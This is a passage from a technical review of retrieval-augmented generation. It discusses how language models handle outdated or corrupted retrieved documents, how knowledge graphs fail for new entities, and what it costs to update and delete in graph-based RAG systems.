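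Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers were wrong. These rates appear to cover all 100 legal and 87 medical questions, including those the model would have got wrong without retrieval, so they can't be compared with the poisoning rates above. The formula may also give too little weight to small differences in age. If an index spans 40 years, a document four years newer gains only 0.05, which a slight difference in similarity can cancel. In a simpler, idealised test, a rule that favoured the most recent document eliminated poisoning for GPT-4o and a Claude model.

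### When every retrieved document is wrong

A much larger test of wrong documents had similar results. For *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write corrupted versions of each. One kind, factual corruption, replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one but keeps the authoritative tone. They put all 182,546 documents in one index and used filters to control which versions each search could return. They then tested five models on 700 questions, with a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged trust in the documents.

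| Reader | No retrieval | Correct documents only | Factually corrupted documents only | Unfiltered store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 52% | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 100% | 30% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 99% | 27% | 75% |

The five models scored almost the same with correct documents, but with corrupted ones Llama fell to 27%, about what guessing among four options would achieve. Without documents, Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6, yet corrupted documents lowered its score by 70 points and Opus's by only 25. An operator therefore can't tell which model will be robust to corrupted documents by comparing scores with correct documents or with none.

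The last column helps explain why an outdated passage does more harm when the current one is missing. In the unfiltered store, about 79% of the retrieved chunks were corrupted, yet all five models did far better than when every document was wrong. This is partly because the unfiltered store also contained milder corruptions, such as irrelevant filler, which lowered the models' scores by five points or less. But the models also had some chance of seeing the correct document.

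Yang and colleagues intend factual corruption to represent outdated or mistyped entries, but an outdated value, unlike a corrupted exam answer, was once correct and probably appears many times in the model's training data. A real outdated document could therefore be more persuasive than a synthetic one. However, each synthetic article states the answer to one exam question outright, which ordinary documents rarely do, so both the gain from correct documents and the loss from corrupted ones may be exaggerated. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures.

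### Do models consider whether a fact can change?

Someone who reads that a baseball player has joined a new team will probably believe it, because players change teams, but should reject a claim that the player was born in a different city than they remember. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether language models make this distinction in *When Facts Change*. Their dataset, WikiRecentChanges, contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number that can't change, such as birthplaces. Almost all the models had finished training before 2025.

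The researchers paired the changed facts with true, up-to-date passages and the permanent facts with false ones. A model that considered whether a fact could change would accept the true passages and reject the false ones. They also tried a second prompt that gave the model the current date and its training cutoff and told it to consider whether the answer could change over time.

| Reader | Correct on changed facts: usual prompt → second prompt | Misled on permanent facts: usual prompt → second prompt |
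|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83% → 80% | 94% → 92% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 81% → 87% | 87% → 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% → 72% | 59% → 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% → 75% | 58% → 58% |

With the usual prompt, the models accepted most passages of both kinds. Their written reasoning mentioned whether the fact could change in 3% to 36% of cases for changed facts, depending on the model, but in at most 1.3% for permanent ones. The smaller models often missed the conflict. Qwen-3-8B noted a disagreement in only 17% of cases with false passages, although it had answered half of those questions correctly without a passage. GPT-OSS-120B identified changed facts as changeable 91% of the time but used this to settle the conflict only 63% of the time.

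Wallat and colleagues conclude that prompting models to consider whether a fact can change doesn't consistently improve their accuracy. This is fair for permanent facts, where the second prompt made almost no difference. But for changed facts, the two GPT-OSS models gained 11 and 20 points, which would be useful in a working system.

Recognizing that a fact can change isn't enough to protect a model from outdated documents. PayPal's chief executive can change, so a model that favors documents on changeable facts would accept an old article naming Alex Chriss even if its training data named Enrique Lores as his successor. To reject the article, the model would also need a way to determine that its own information was newer. Wallat and colleagues tested only new passages against old memories, so their results don't show how well models handle outdated passages when their memories are newer.

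### When following the document is right

The designer of a RAG system usually wants the language model to follow the retrieved documents. These documents may contain private information that no model has seen in training, and a user can check an answer against a cited passage. They are also the main way to correct a model about anything that changed after its training.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, measured how much this last benefit is worth. They compared versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorted facts into those that had stayed the same, those that had changed and those that were new. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions were:

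| | From memory | With 15 retrieved chunks | With the exact supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts, correct | 32% | 78% | 87% |
| New facts, correct | 11% | 73% | 84% |
| Changed facts, correct | 7% | 49% | 75% |
| Changed facts, old value given | 18% | 24% | 8% |

With retrieval, the model gave seven times as many correct answers about changed facts, but it still did much worse on them than on the other two groups. In about a quarter of cases, it gave an old value despite having passages from current articles. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's memory interferes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model gave old values more often with retrieved passages than without them. Current articles often mention earlier values too, so the model may have taken some of the old values from the passages.

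The benefit also depended on finding the right passage. On questions that required combining several facts, retrieval raised accuracy only from 14% to 18% for changed facts and lowered it from 22% to 19% for unchanged facts. When the model was given the supporting text, accuracy reached 60% for changed facts and 56% for unchanged facts.

A model that always follows the retrieved documents will be right about as often as they are, so following them is better than relying on memory if the share of correct documents is higher than the model's unaided accuracy on the same questions. For the changed facts in EvoWiki, where memory was right 7% of the time, even a poor document store would help. For the reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 was right at least 92% of the time without documents, so a store in which a tenth of the documents were outdated could make it less accurate.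 As models learn more, the same store becomes more likely to lower their accuracy on facts that changed before their training ended.

Ideally, a model would follow documents only when they are more reliable than its memory, but prompting it to check is not enough. Tang and colleagues had Llama compare its retrieved answers with its own memory and revise them where necessary. Accuracy fell from 49% to 36% on changed facts and from 78% to 60% on unchanged ones. This was a small model from 2024, and Opus 4.6's results with corrupted documents suggest that newer models can better judge which source to trust.

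Whether the model should follow an outdated document also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a company's 2019 travel policy allowed needs an answer based on the 2019 document. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, the models followed a false document almost every time when told to use only that document. When told to answer from their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So a designer can influence which source a model uses, but telling it to ignore a document does not work reliably with some models.

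## Why does a knowledge graph break when new entities appear?

Some questions need facts from several documents, and one search for similar passages may not find them all. To handle such questions, graph-based RAG systems extract entities and relations from their documents and store them as a knowledge graph. Answers then depend on several kinds of records derived from the documents. When a new company or product appears, any of these records can be missing or wrong, even if the system already stores a document about it.

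### Building and searching the graph

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) describes GraphRAG, a widely used design from Microsoft. GraphRAG splits documents into chunks and has a language model list the entities and relations in each chunk, with short descriptions. In one example, an article reports that the chipmaker NeoChip has just started trading on a stock exchange and mentions that Quantum Systems acquired it in 2016. The model extracts both companies and a relation in which Quantum owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The article doesn't give an end date for the ownership, so the model inferred that part of the record.

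The system then merges mentions of the same entity, a task called entity resolution. The published version merges two names only if they are spelled identically. Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to one another. It splits these into smaller communities until none can be split further.

Finally, a language model writes a summary of every community. For the smallest communities, it reads the descriptions of nodes and edges, starting with the best connected, until the prompt is full. For larger ones, it reads summaries of the smaller communities within them in place of descriptions that don't fit. A single sentence in a document can therefore affect a node, an edge and a summary at every level above them.

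Such a graph has two main uses. To answer a specific question, a system can start at an entity in the question and follow edges towards the answer. To answer a broad question, such as what the main themes of a collection are, GraphRAG gives the summaries to a model in batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch, scores it for helpfulness, and combines the best partial answers into a final one.

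### A path with no next step

*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the time zone of Apple's headquarters. The search starts at Apple, follows an edge to Cupertino and looks for a time-zone edge. If that edge is missing, the search stops there. The paper's system, GoG, has the language model supply the missing fact from memory, which works for Cupertino but not for a company founded after the model was trained.

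If the entity in the question has no node, the search may start from the wrong place. INSES, the method described in *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026), starts from the node whose embedding is closest to that of the name in the question. It sets no minimum similarity, so it always returns a node. A question about a new phone would probably start from last year's model, and the answer could be wrong even if every edge the system followed was correct. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes DoM, a system that combines graphs with text. It retrieves several candidate nodes and lets a language model reject them all.

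The same mistake can happen partway along a path. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, call it retrieval hallucination: the right node is missing, the ranking returns the best of the others, and the search continues from there. Their system, CS-RAG, turns the candidates' scores into probabilities p and calculates

effective number of candidates = 1 / Σ p²

Two equally likely candidates give 2, while candidates at 90% and 10% give 1.2. If the result is above a threshold, set between 1.5 and 2.0 depending on the dataset, the system stops following the graph for that step and retrieves passages instead. Without this check and the switch to passages, F1 on a set of multi-step questions called HotpotQA fell from 69.8 to 64.7. (F1 is a score out of 100 that rewards complete answers and penalises wrong additions.)

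The check measures whether one candidate stands out, not whether it is correct. A lone candidate always gives 1 and passes, so if the graph contains only a new entity's predecessor, the check may accept the wrong node.

### Duplicate nodes and false merges

When a new name arrives, the system has to determine whether it already has a node for that entity. Rajah (2026) describes in *post-graph-rag* how "Babbage", "Charles Babbage" and "C. Babbage" can become three nodes, each with some of the facts. According to Edge and colleagues, GraphRAG works well despite duplicates because they usually end up in the same community, where one summary covers them all. That helps with broad questions, but a search that follows edges can't get from one duplicate to another unless an edge joins them.

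Gao and Metaxas found separate nodes for "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies" in a graph of an article about butterflies. Merging them could produce the false claim that all butterflies lay eggs. INSES instead adds temporary links between similar nodes during each search, and a language model discards the unhelpful links. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, this raised exact-match accuracy from 32% to 44%.

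The opposite mistake is to merge a new entity with an older one. For example, *Us* is the title of a 2019 American horror film and of a 2025 Thai television series. Matching by exact spelling would merge them into one node that lists both casts. Rajah's system also matches aliases, but it allows only one node per name within a workspace, so the two would still share a node unless the extraction step gave them different names.

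*TempEL* (2023) tested how well models match names to the right entries in yearly copies of Wikipedia from 2013 to 2022. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9% for new entities, compared with at most 3.1% for entities present throughout. This is evidence of real change over time, although the models tested are now several years old.

### Relations outside the schema

Some graphs allow only a fixed list of relation types. If the list includes "owns" and "supplies" but not "merged into", the system has to discard a merger or mislabel it. A vague label is little better. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the extraction model stores an actor's Oscar nomination as "associated with", which doesn't show whether he was nominated for the award, won it or presented it.

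Rajah's system rejects vague relations and can map the rest onto an approved vocabulary. This keeps the graph tidy, but someone has to extend the vocabulary when a new kind of relation appears. Free-text labels avoid that work, but the graph may then store the same relation under several names.

### Entities without a vector

Some systems predict missing edges from graph embeddings, which are vectors learned from the graph's existing edges. In TransE, a well-known early method, training adjusts the vectors so that for each true edge from h to t with relation r,

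h + r ≈ t

A knowledge graph embedding method keeps its vectors in a table with one row per entity. A company that appeared after training has no row, so the method can't make any prediction about it, even if the document store contains a hundred articles about the company. The developer has to train a vector for it or use a model that computes one from a text description.

*AgREE* (Zhao, Conia and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 332 new Wikidata entities, such as films, albums and television series, with 3,664 facts about them. The entities all began between 1 January and 1 May 2025, after the July 2024 training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3, the language model used in the paper's own system. Each test hid one end of an edge, such as the genre of the Korean series *Love Scout*, and the method had to supply it.

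AgREE is an agent that can search Wikipedia, judge whether the results are sufficient, and search Google if they aren't. ReAct, the other agent in the test, could search only Wikipedia. The table shows how often each method's first answer matched the hidden answer, with results on established Wikidata entities for comparison.

| Method | Established entities | New entities |
|---|---|---|
| KGT5-Context, trained on the graph and descriptions | 62.7% | 0.0% |
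| SimKGC, trained to compare text descriptions | 59.7% | 14.8% |
| ReAct | Not reported | 30.2% |
| AgREE | 67.2% | 45.2% |

The trained methods lost most or all of their accuracy, while the agents could look up information they lacked. KGT5-Context's score of exactly zero is surprising because some genres are easy to guess from a description. A mismatch between the model and the test may have contributed. AgREE's access to Google probably explains part of its lead over ReAct.

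AgREE's 45.2% understates its accuracy in one respect. A series has many cast members, but the scoring accepted only the hidden one. With ten guesses, AgREE found the hidden answer 75.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for multiple correct answers, on which AgREE scored 88.9% and ReAct 55.6%. Those figures match eight ninths and five ninths, so they may come from as few as nine test cases.

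Searching doesn't guarantee a complete record either. For the Korean series *Resident Playbook*, AgREE found the main actors and judged its information comprehensive, but it missed Lee Bong-ryun, a supporting actor. A new node can therefore still lack the edge needed to answer a question. The experiment tested only whether methods could fill in the graph, not how much the added edges would improve a RAG system's answers.

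### Two companies become one

A graph might contain a battery maker called Brantick and a carmaker called Lowmoor. Brantick is in one community with its factories and its lithium supplier, Corvane, while Lowmoor is in another with its cars and dealers. The first community's summary describes Brantick as an independent company, and the second describes Lowmoor as a carmaker that buys batteries from outside firms.

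On 1 June the two companies merge to form a new company, Averil, and issue a press release. Nobody edits the old annual reports, which are still accurate for their years. Both summaries are now wrong, but a system that looks for changes in its stored documents will find none, and every extracted fact will still match its source text.

Suppose the system extracts three edges from the press release, linking Averil to each firm and the two firms to each other, but keeps its old communities and summaries. Some questions now work and others still fail:

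| Question | Old graph | New edges, old summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies lithium to Averil? | No node to start from | Corvane, by way of Brantick |
| How are Brantick and Lowmoor connected? | No path between them | They merged to form Averil |
| Which independent battery makers are there? | List includes Brantick | List still includes Brantick |

The third question is broad, so the system answers it from the summaries. Adding edges doesn't update summaries that a model has already written, and higher-level summaries may repeat the error. Old edges can also produce wrong answers, such as the name of Lowmoor's former chief executive, unless the system records that they no longer hold, as a later section explains.

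Rewriting the two summaries may not be enough, because the communities themselves may need to change. The Leiden algorithm often works by maximising modularity, which compares the number of edges inside communities with the number expected by chance. Joining two communities raises modularity if the number of edges between them is greater than

K₁ × K₂ / 2m

where m is the number of edges in the graph, and K₁ and K₂ are the total numbers of edge ends at each community's nodes. If the graph has 1,000 edges and each community has 50 edge ends, the threshold is 1.25, rising to 1.4 when the new edges are counted. Once Averil joins either community, two edges run between them. A fresh run would therefore probably combine the communities, and a single new summary should replace both old ones.

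*A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that methods based on entity communities still need full reconstruction after updates. *Position* (2026) adds that most graph systems rely on static snapshots.

### Experiments that delete edges

Many tests of incomplete graphs start with a complete graph and remove edges. Xu and colleagues took questions from ComplexWebQuestions and the easier WebQSP, and randomly deleted some of the Freebase edges on the path to each answer. The table shows the share of questions that Think-on-Graph (ToG) answered correctly. In ToG, a language model, here GPT-3.5, chooses which edges to follow.

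| Share of crucial edges deleted | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 70.3% |
| 40% | 37.9% | 61.4% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 60.6% |
| 80% | 31.4% | 55.9% |

GoG scored 38.8% and 62.6% when it ran on GPT-3.5 without any graph. ToG therefore did slightly worse than a system with no graph once 40% of the crucial edges were missing.

The effect of missing edges depends on where they are as well as how many are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of the edges from the small graphs behind 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. Removing the edges closest to the answer did the most damage to every system, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing edges at random lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1 points. Removing edges around the entity in the question that didn't touch the answer lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and improved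 five of the systems, probably because it left fewer distractions.

Four language models that read the edges directly scored an average of 26.7 points lower when they lost edges near the answer in a small graph, and 7.4 points lower in a large one. A new entity usually has few edges at first, so it resembles the small graphs. However, the test always kept at least one edge, and an entity that the system has not yet added has none.

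GoG's method of filling gaps from memory is also unreliable. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) ran GoG with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, after deleting 40% of the crucial edges. Only 2.6% of the edges it generated for ComplexWebQuestions and 13.5% for WebQSP exactly matched a deleted edge.

Requiring a supporting passage for each new edge would reject many correct edges. In a search of all 6,040 articles in the collection, 76% to 96% of the correct edges had no single passage that supported them. The problem is probably smaller for a new entity whose edges come from a news article, because the system can keep the passage it extracted them from.

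### Experiments with real change

Deleting edges from a knowledge graph doesn't change what the language model learned in training, so the model can often supply the deleted fact. New facts are harder to handle because they may be missing from the model as well as the graph. To test this, Liu and colleagues used current Wikipedia text to create IKGWQ, a dataset of 200 questions whose answers were missing from Freebase, which stopped accepting new facts in 2015. An entity was missing for 38 of the questions, and only a relation was missing for the other 162.

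The table compares IKGWQ with ComplexWebQuestions after 40% of crucial edges were deleted. All the methods used DeepSeek-V3. PoG is another method that follows paths through the graph.

| Method | Deleted edges | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| ToG | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| PoG | 55.9% | 27.5% |
| GoG | 60.4% | 49.5% |
| DoM (graph and Wikipedia passages) | 62.0% | 84.5% |

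PoG and GoG did better than the model without a graph when edges were deleted, but all three graph-only methods did worse than that model under real change, GoG by only three questions. Artificial deletion can therefore make an incomplete graph look more useful than it would be in practice.

DeepSeek-V3 answered half of these questions from memory, since they were newer than Freebase but not always newer than its training data. When Kang and colleagues ran GoG on the same dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, which had presumably memorized fewer of the facts, GoG scored 13.5%.

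DoM's large lead shows the value of current text, but the conditions were favourable because its passages came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the questions. The main comparison includes no system that used passages alone, so it doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

### What plain passage retrieval can do

Plain passage retrieval doesn't need a node, edge or summary for a new entity. Keyword search, for example, can find Averil once the index contains one chunk that names it.

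Damage to a graph doesn't affect passage retrieval either. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, it scored 7.7% on ComplexWebQuestions and 33.7% on WebQSP, whether 20% or 40% of the crucial edges were missing. But the same model scored higher without retrieval, at 13.0% and 39.7%, and GoG scored at least 39% and 64%. The researchers attribute passage retrieval's poor results to questions that need several steps. In the merger example, a search for Averil's lithium supplier would find the press release, but might not find the older document about Corvane without a second search for Brantick.

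The comparison depends heavily on the questions. Gao and Metaxas tested several systems on three sets of multi-step questions and used a language model to judge the answers. LightRAG is a graph-based system that also searches text by similarity.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten passages | 37% | 44% | 77% |
| GraphRAG | 36% | 43% | 61% |
| LightRAG | 42% | 58% | 77% |
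| INSES, with plain retrieval for simple questions | 47% | 71% | 80% |

GraphRAG's summaries are better suited to broad questions than to these short factual ones, which partly explains its low scores. INSES did best, but it used plain retrieval for 86% of the HotpotQA questions. The documents in this test did not change, so the results show what a graph adds when it is up to date.

Ma and colleagues provide evidence on how far passages can make up for a poor graph. They had five language models of different quality extract graphs from the same documents. HippoRAG2, a system that ranks passages by following links in the graph, scored 22.8 on HotpotQA with the worst graph and 66.2 with the best. CS-RAG scored 66.4 with the worst graph and 70.6 with the best.

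With the worst graph, only 16% of CS-RAG's steps passed the check for continuing through the graph, so it relied on passages for most of the rest. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from splitting a question into steps and searching for each one, which doesn't require a complete graph. An operator who keeps the original chunks searchable can use the same approach for questions about Averil as soon as the press release is in the index, even if the graph hasn't been updated.

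## Can a graph be brought up to date without rebuilding it?

The simplest way to correct a graph's outdated summaries is to discard the graph and rebuild it from the current documents. Whether doing this every night is practical depends mainly on the size of the collection.

### What a rebuild costs

Most of the cost comes from using the language model for extraction and summaries. *Position* cites an early measurement in which GraphRAG took 281 minutes to index a million tokens with GPT-4. In *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran GraphRAG with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, on 384 earnings call transcripts containing about 1.3 million tokens. To index them, the model read and wrote 54.8 million tokens, about 43 times as many.

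Rebuilding the graph for a small collection doesn't cost much. Allu (2026), in *LIGHTFOOT*, indexed 11,402 short passages with four graph systems and an open model with 70 billion parameters. The cost ranged from $1.64 for Allu's own system, Lightfoot, to about $9.50 for LightRAG. At the same prices, GraphRAG's 54.8 million tokens would cost a little over $9, so rebuilding nightly would cost about $280 a month. If the cost grows in proportion to the text, a collection a thousand times larger would cost over $9,000 per rebuild.

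Indexing time can become a limit sooner. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that its system, HyGRAG, took 6.4 hours to index 3.1 million tokens with a small model. In the same paper's experiments, GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG2 each ran for more than two days on a collection of 8.1 million tokens.

### What counts as a good update

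A good update produces the same graph, or nearly the same, as a rebuild from the current documents. Let G(A) be the graph that a system builds from a set of documents A. Adding a second set B should give G(A ∪ B), the graph of both sets, and then deleting B should give G(A). If a system meets this standard, the order in which documents were added does not affect the graph, and nothing from a deleted document remains in it.

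Language models rarely write the same summary twice, so an exact comparison of an updated graph with a rebuilt one requires saving the model's output and reusing it in the rebuild. Most researchers instead ask the same questions of both graphs and compare the accuracy of the answers. Neither comparison tests whether the graph is true, because a graph rebuilt from old annual reports would repeat any outdated claims in them about Brantick, the battery maker in the merger example.

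### Merging new nodes and edges

LightRAG extracts entities and relations from each new document, much as GraphRAG does, and adds the new ones to the existing graph. If an entity is already in the graph, another model call combines its old and new descriptions into one. The rest of the graph doesn't change, so the computation needed for an update depends mainly on the amount of new text.

LightRAG has no community summaries to keep up to date, but its descriptions can still become outdated. After the merger, the model would have to combine "independent battery maker" with "merged with Lowmoor on 1 June" in Brantick's description, and it might keep both statements. The press release doesn't mention Corvane, the lithium supplier, so Corvane's description could still describe Brantick as an independent customer. The wording also depends on the order in which LightRAG processes the documents,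 because each merged description builds on the one before.

An update can also fail without any warning. In Allu's first run, LightRAG abandoned most of its work after an embedding request timed out, then finished normally with only 31% of the chunks indexed. Its top five results contained 24% of the passages needed to answer the questions, compared with about 48% after a complete run. Counting the indexed chunks after every update would catch this.

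### Rewriting only the summaries above new text

*EraRAG* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) limits the work of updating a store made of chunks and layers of summaries. To build the lowest layer, it draws a fixed set of random hyperplanes, flat surfaces that each divide the embedding space in two. It gives each chunk a 1 or a 0 for each hyperplane, depending on which side the chunk's vector is on. The resulting string of digits labels the chunk's bucket.

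Similar chunks tend to get similar labels. The chance that a random hyperplane leaves two vectors on the same side is

1 − θ/π

where θ is the angle between them in radians. (The paper gives (1 + cos θ)/2, which is correct only at 0°, 90° and 180°.) Even so, with the 16 hyperplanes that HyGRAG uses for the same purpose, two chunks only 10° apart would share a whole label just 40% of the time. EraRAG therefore merges buckets that are too small with others whose labels differ in few digits, and it splits buckets that are too large. A language model summarises each of the resulting segments. The system then treats the summaries as chunks and repeats the process to build the next layer.

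EraRAG keeps the hyperplanes from the first build, so a new chunk gets the label it would have received then. The system puts the chunk in its bucket, splits or merges the bucket if its size is now outside the limits, and has the model rewrite the summary of any segment that changed. The new summary replaces the old one in the layer above, and the same steps repeat there.

Suppose a store has 10,000 chunks in 1,000 bottom-level segments of ten, and each higher layer also works in groups of ten. A full build needs 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 summaries. Adding one chunk means rewriting only 4 summaries, one in each layer, as long as no group splits or merges. The number rises a little if a rewritten summary gets a different label and moves to another group.

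Larger batches save less compared with a full rebuild, because the new chunks spread across the tree. If 500 chunks landed at random, they would touch about 394 segments and nearly every group above them, so the model would write about 500 summaries, 45% of a full build. But adding the same chunks one at a time would take 2,000 summaries, almost twice the number in a rebuild. An operator who can tolerate a delay should therefore add new documents in batches.

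Zhang and colleagues prove that the time to add Δ chunks grows no faster than

Δ(nd + S)

where n is the number of hyperplanes, d is the length of each vector and S is the cost of one summary. The size of the existing store does not appear in this bound because the proof assumes a fixed number of layers. If the tree could keep growing, each tenfold increase in the example would add a layer, and with it one more summary for each new chunk.

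In their main test, Zhang and colleagues built a store from half of a collection and added the rest in ten equal steps. They compared EraRAG with RAPTOR, an earlier system that also builds a tree of summaries but has to rebuild it at each step. EraRAG used up to 57.6% fewer tokens and up to 77.5% less time. To add a single entry of two chunks, EraRAG took about 20 seconds and used less than a tenth of RAPTOR's time and tokens.

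The updated store did not always match a rebuild. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of a collection went into the first build and then added the remainder. The final documents were the same in every case, but the results on multi-step questions were not:

| Share of documents in the first build | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.3% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 14.0% |
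| 30% | 58.2% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 39.3% |
| 100% | 62.9% | 42.9% |

A store that started empty and grew through updates was over 20 points less accurate than one built in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a poor initial structure, which later additions don't repair. A store first built from half of the documents and then updated with the rest was almost as accurate as one built from all of them. Rebuilding whenever the collection doubles in size may therefore be enough. Together, those rebuilds would process at most about twice as much text as the last one alone.

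EraRAG also leaves some summaries stale. The press release about Averil, the merged company, would go into one bucket, and the model would rewrite only the summaries above that bucket. If the old Brantick reports were in a different bucket, their summary would still describe Brantick as an independent company. The old chunks would stay searchable too, because the update procedure covers only additions.

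HyGRAG uses a similar tree but groups entities and chunks together. A model summarizes each new document, and the system compares the summary with the existing communities, starting at the lowest layer. It attaches the document to the most similar community if the similarity is above 0.65, and otherwise tries the next layer up. The model then rewrites that community's summary and those above it. HyGRAG reports a loss of 1–2% compared with a single full build, much less than EraRAG's worst cases.

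Rewriting a summary can introduce new errors. When the HyGRAG team checked 100 summaries by a small Llama model, 17% contained invented material, mostly because the model had added outside knowledge. With GPT-4o-mini, the share was 7%. A model's outside knowledge can be out of date, so a new summary may contain an old fact that appears in none of its sources.

### Filing facts under dates

Temporal GraphRAG, a system by Han and colleagues, attaches a date to every relation and keeps relations from different dates as separate edges. It also has a tree of time periods above the graph, with years divided into quarters, quarters into months, and months into days. A language model writes a report on each period from the relations dated to it and the reports on the shorter periods inside it.

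When a document arrives, the system extracts its dated relations, adds them to the graph and creates any missing time periods. It writes reports for the new periods and rewrites those for the longer periods that contain them. An earnings call on 14 February 2024, for example, would affect the reports for that day, that month, the first quarter and the year. The 2023 reports need no change, because events in 2024 don't make them wrong.

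To test updates, Han and colleagues built ECT-QA using 480 earnings-call transcripts from 24 companies. The 384 transcripts from 2020 to 2023 formed the original store, and the 96 from 2024 were the update. Of the 1,005 factual questions, 656 needed only the older transcripts and 349 needed information from 2024. A typical question asks in which quarter of a given period a company had its highest profit margin. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged what share of each was correct. Token counts include input and output.

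| Method | Old questions, before update | Old questions, after update | New questions | Tokens to build | Tokens to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages supplied | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% | None | None |
| Plain passage retrieval | 38.5% | 36.6% | 39.0% | None | None |
| GraphRAG | 40.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 54.8 million | 37.8 million |
| LightRAG | 40.6% | 38.6% | 38.2% | 26.1 million | 7.2 million |
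| HippoRAG2 | 41.0% | 39.9% | 37.2% | 4.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Temporal GraphRAG | 59.9% | 58.7% | 61.7% | 13.4 million | 3.6 million |

The update contained a quarter as many documents as the original store. LightRAG, HippoRAG2 and Temporal GraphRAG used 26–28% as many tokens to process it as they had for the original build, so their token use grew roughly in line with the amount of new text. GraphRAG rewrote all its summaries and used 69% as many tokens as it had for the original build.

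Every retrieval method lost between 1.1 and 2.5 points on the old questions. Plain retrieval, which has no graph, lost 1.9, so the cause was probably the extra transcripts, which can displace older ones from the results. HippoRAG2 was as stable after the update as Temporal GraphRAG, although Han and colleagues present stability as a strength of their method. Temporal GraphRAG's advantage is its lead of nearly 19 points over the next-best method, which it already had before the update. Most of the questions name a period, and Temporal GraphRAG's search can discard relations from other periods.

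These tests compare the methods only with one another, not with graphs rebuilt from all five years of transcripts. Earnings calls are also a favourable case, because each one mostly adds figures for a new quarter. If a company restated its 2022 revenue, the update procedure would add the new figure but has no step for removing the old one.

### What GraphRAG does now

GraphRAG originally had no separate way to add documents, according to *Incremental indexing (adding new content)*, a GitHub discussion where users asked for one. It saved the language model's earlier responses, so it didn't have to extract entities from old chunks again, but it still recreated the graph, recomputed the communities and rewrote the summaries.

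Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* announced an update command that identifies new content and merges it into the existing index. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* states that methods based on entity communities must still be rebuilt in full, but the update command makes this out of date for GraphRAG, the best-known of these methods.

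Evidence conflicts on whether the command recalculates the communities. According to documentation published by Mintlify, it recalculates them on the full graph. Allu reviewed the code of 17 open-source graph systems and found that GraphRAG accepts additions without re-clustering. If Allu is right, Brantick and Lowmoor would stay in separate communities after the merger, and their old summaries could survive. An operator can check by adding a test document that links two communities, running the update, and comparing the result with a full rebuild. According to Mintlify, the command saves its output in a separate folder by default, so the test wouldn't disturb the live index.

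Rajah's system deletes all existing communities before it writes new ones, because any left over would describe a graph that no longer exists. *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (2026) proposes HIT-Leiden, which adjusts the communities as edges are added or removed, so the language model has to rewrite summaries only for the communities that changed.

### Why deletion is harder

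An operator may have to remove a document because a contract has expired, a retention period has ended or someone has used their legal right to erasure. Deleting the document's chunks is easy, but a language model may have mixed its contents into entity descriptions and community summaries. A program can't subtract one document's contribution from a paragraph that combines twenty, so the model has to rewrite the paragraph from the remaining documents and then rewrite every summary based on it.

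In the tree of 10,000 chunks, removing a random tenth would affect about 65% of the bottom-level segments and almost every group above them. The model would have to rewrite about 760 of the 1,111 summaries, so updating the tree after a large deletion saves little work compared with rebuilding it.

Of the 17 systems Allu reviewed, only five can delete a document along with what they derived from it. None of the five has documentation or tests that show whether the resulting graph matches one built without the document. One of them comes from the database company FalkorDB, whose guide *Incremental Updates* describes commands to replace or delete a single document and clean up any entities left orphaned. GraphRAG can't delete documents, because its developers chose to leave removal out when they planned the update feature.

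Allu tested deletion by removing 1,140 of the 11,402 passages from several systems. LightRAG had to rewrite the description of every entity that the deleted passages mentioned, which took 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours. That averages about 12 seconds per passage, so the delay matters mainly for bulk deletions. Afterwards, no system retrieved any of the deleted passages, but Allu did not check whether LightRAG's rewritten descriptions still contained traces of them.

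### How Lightfoot makes deletion exact

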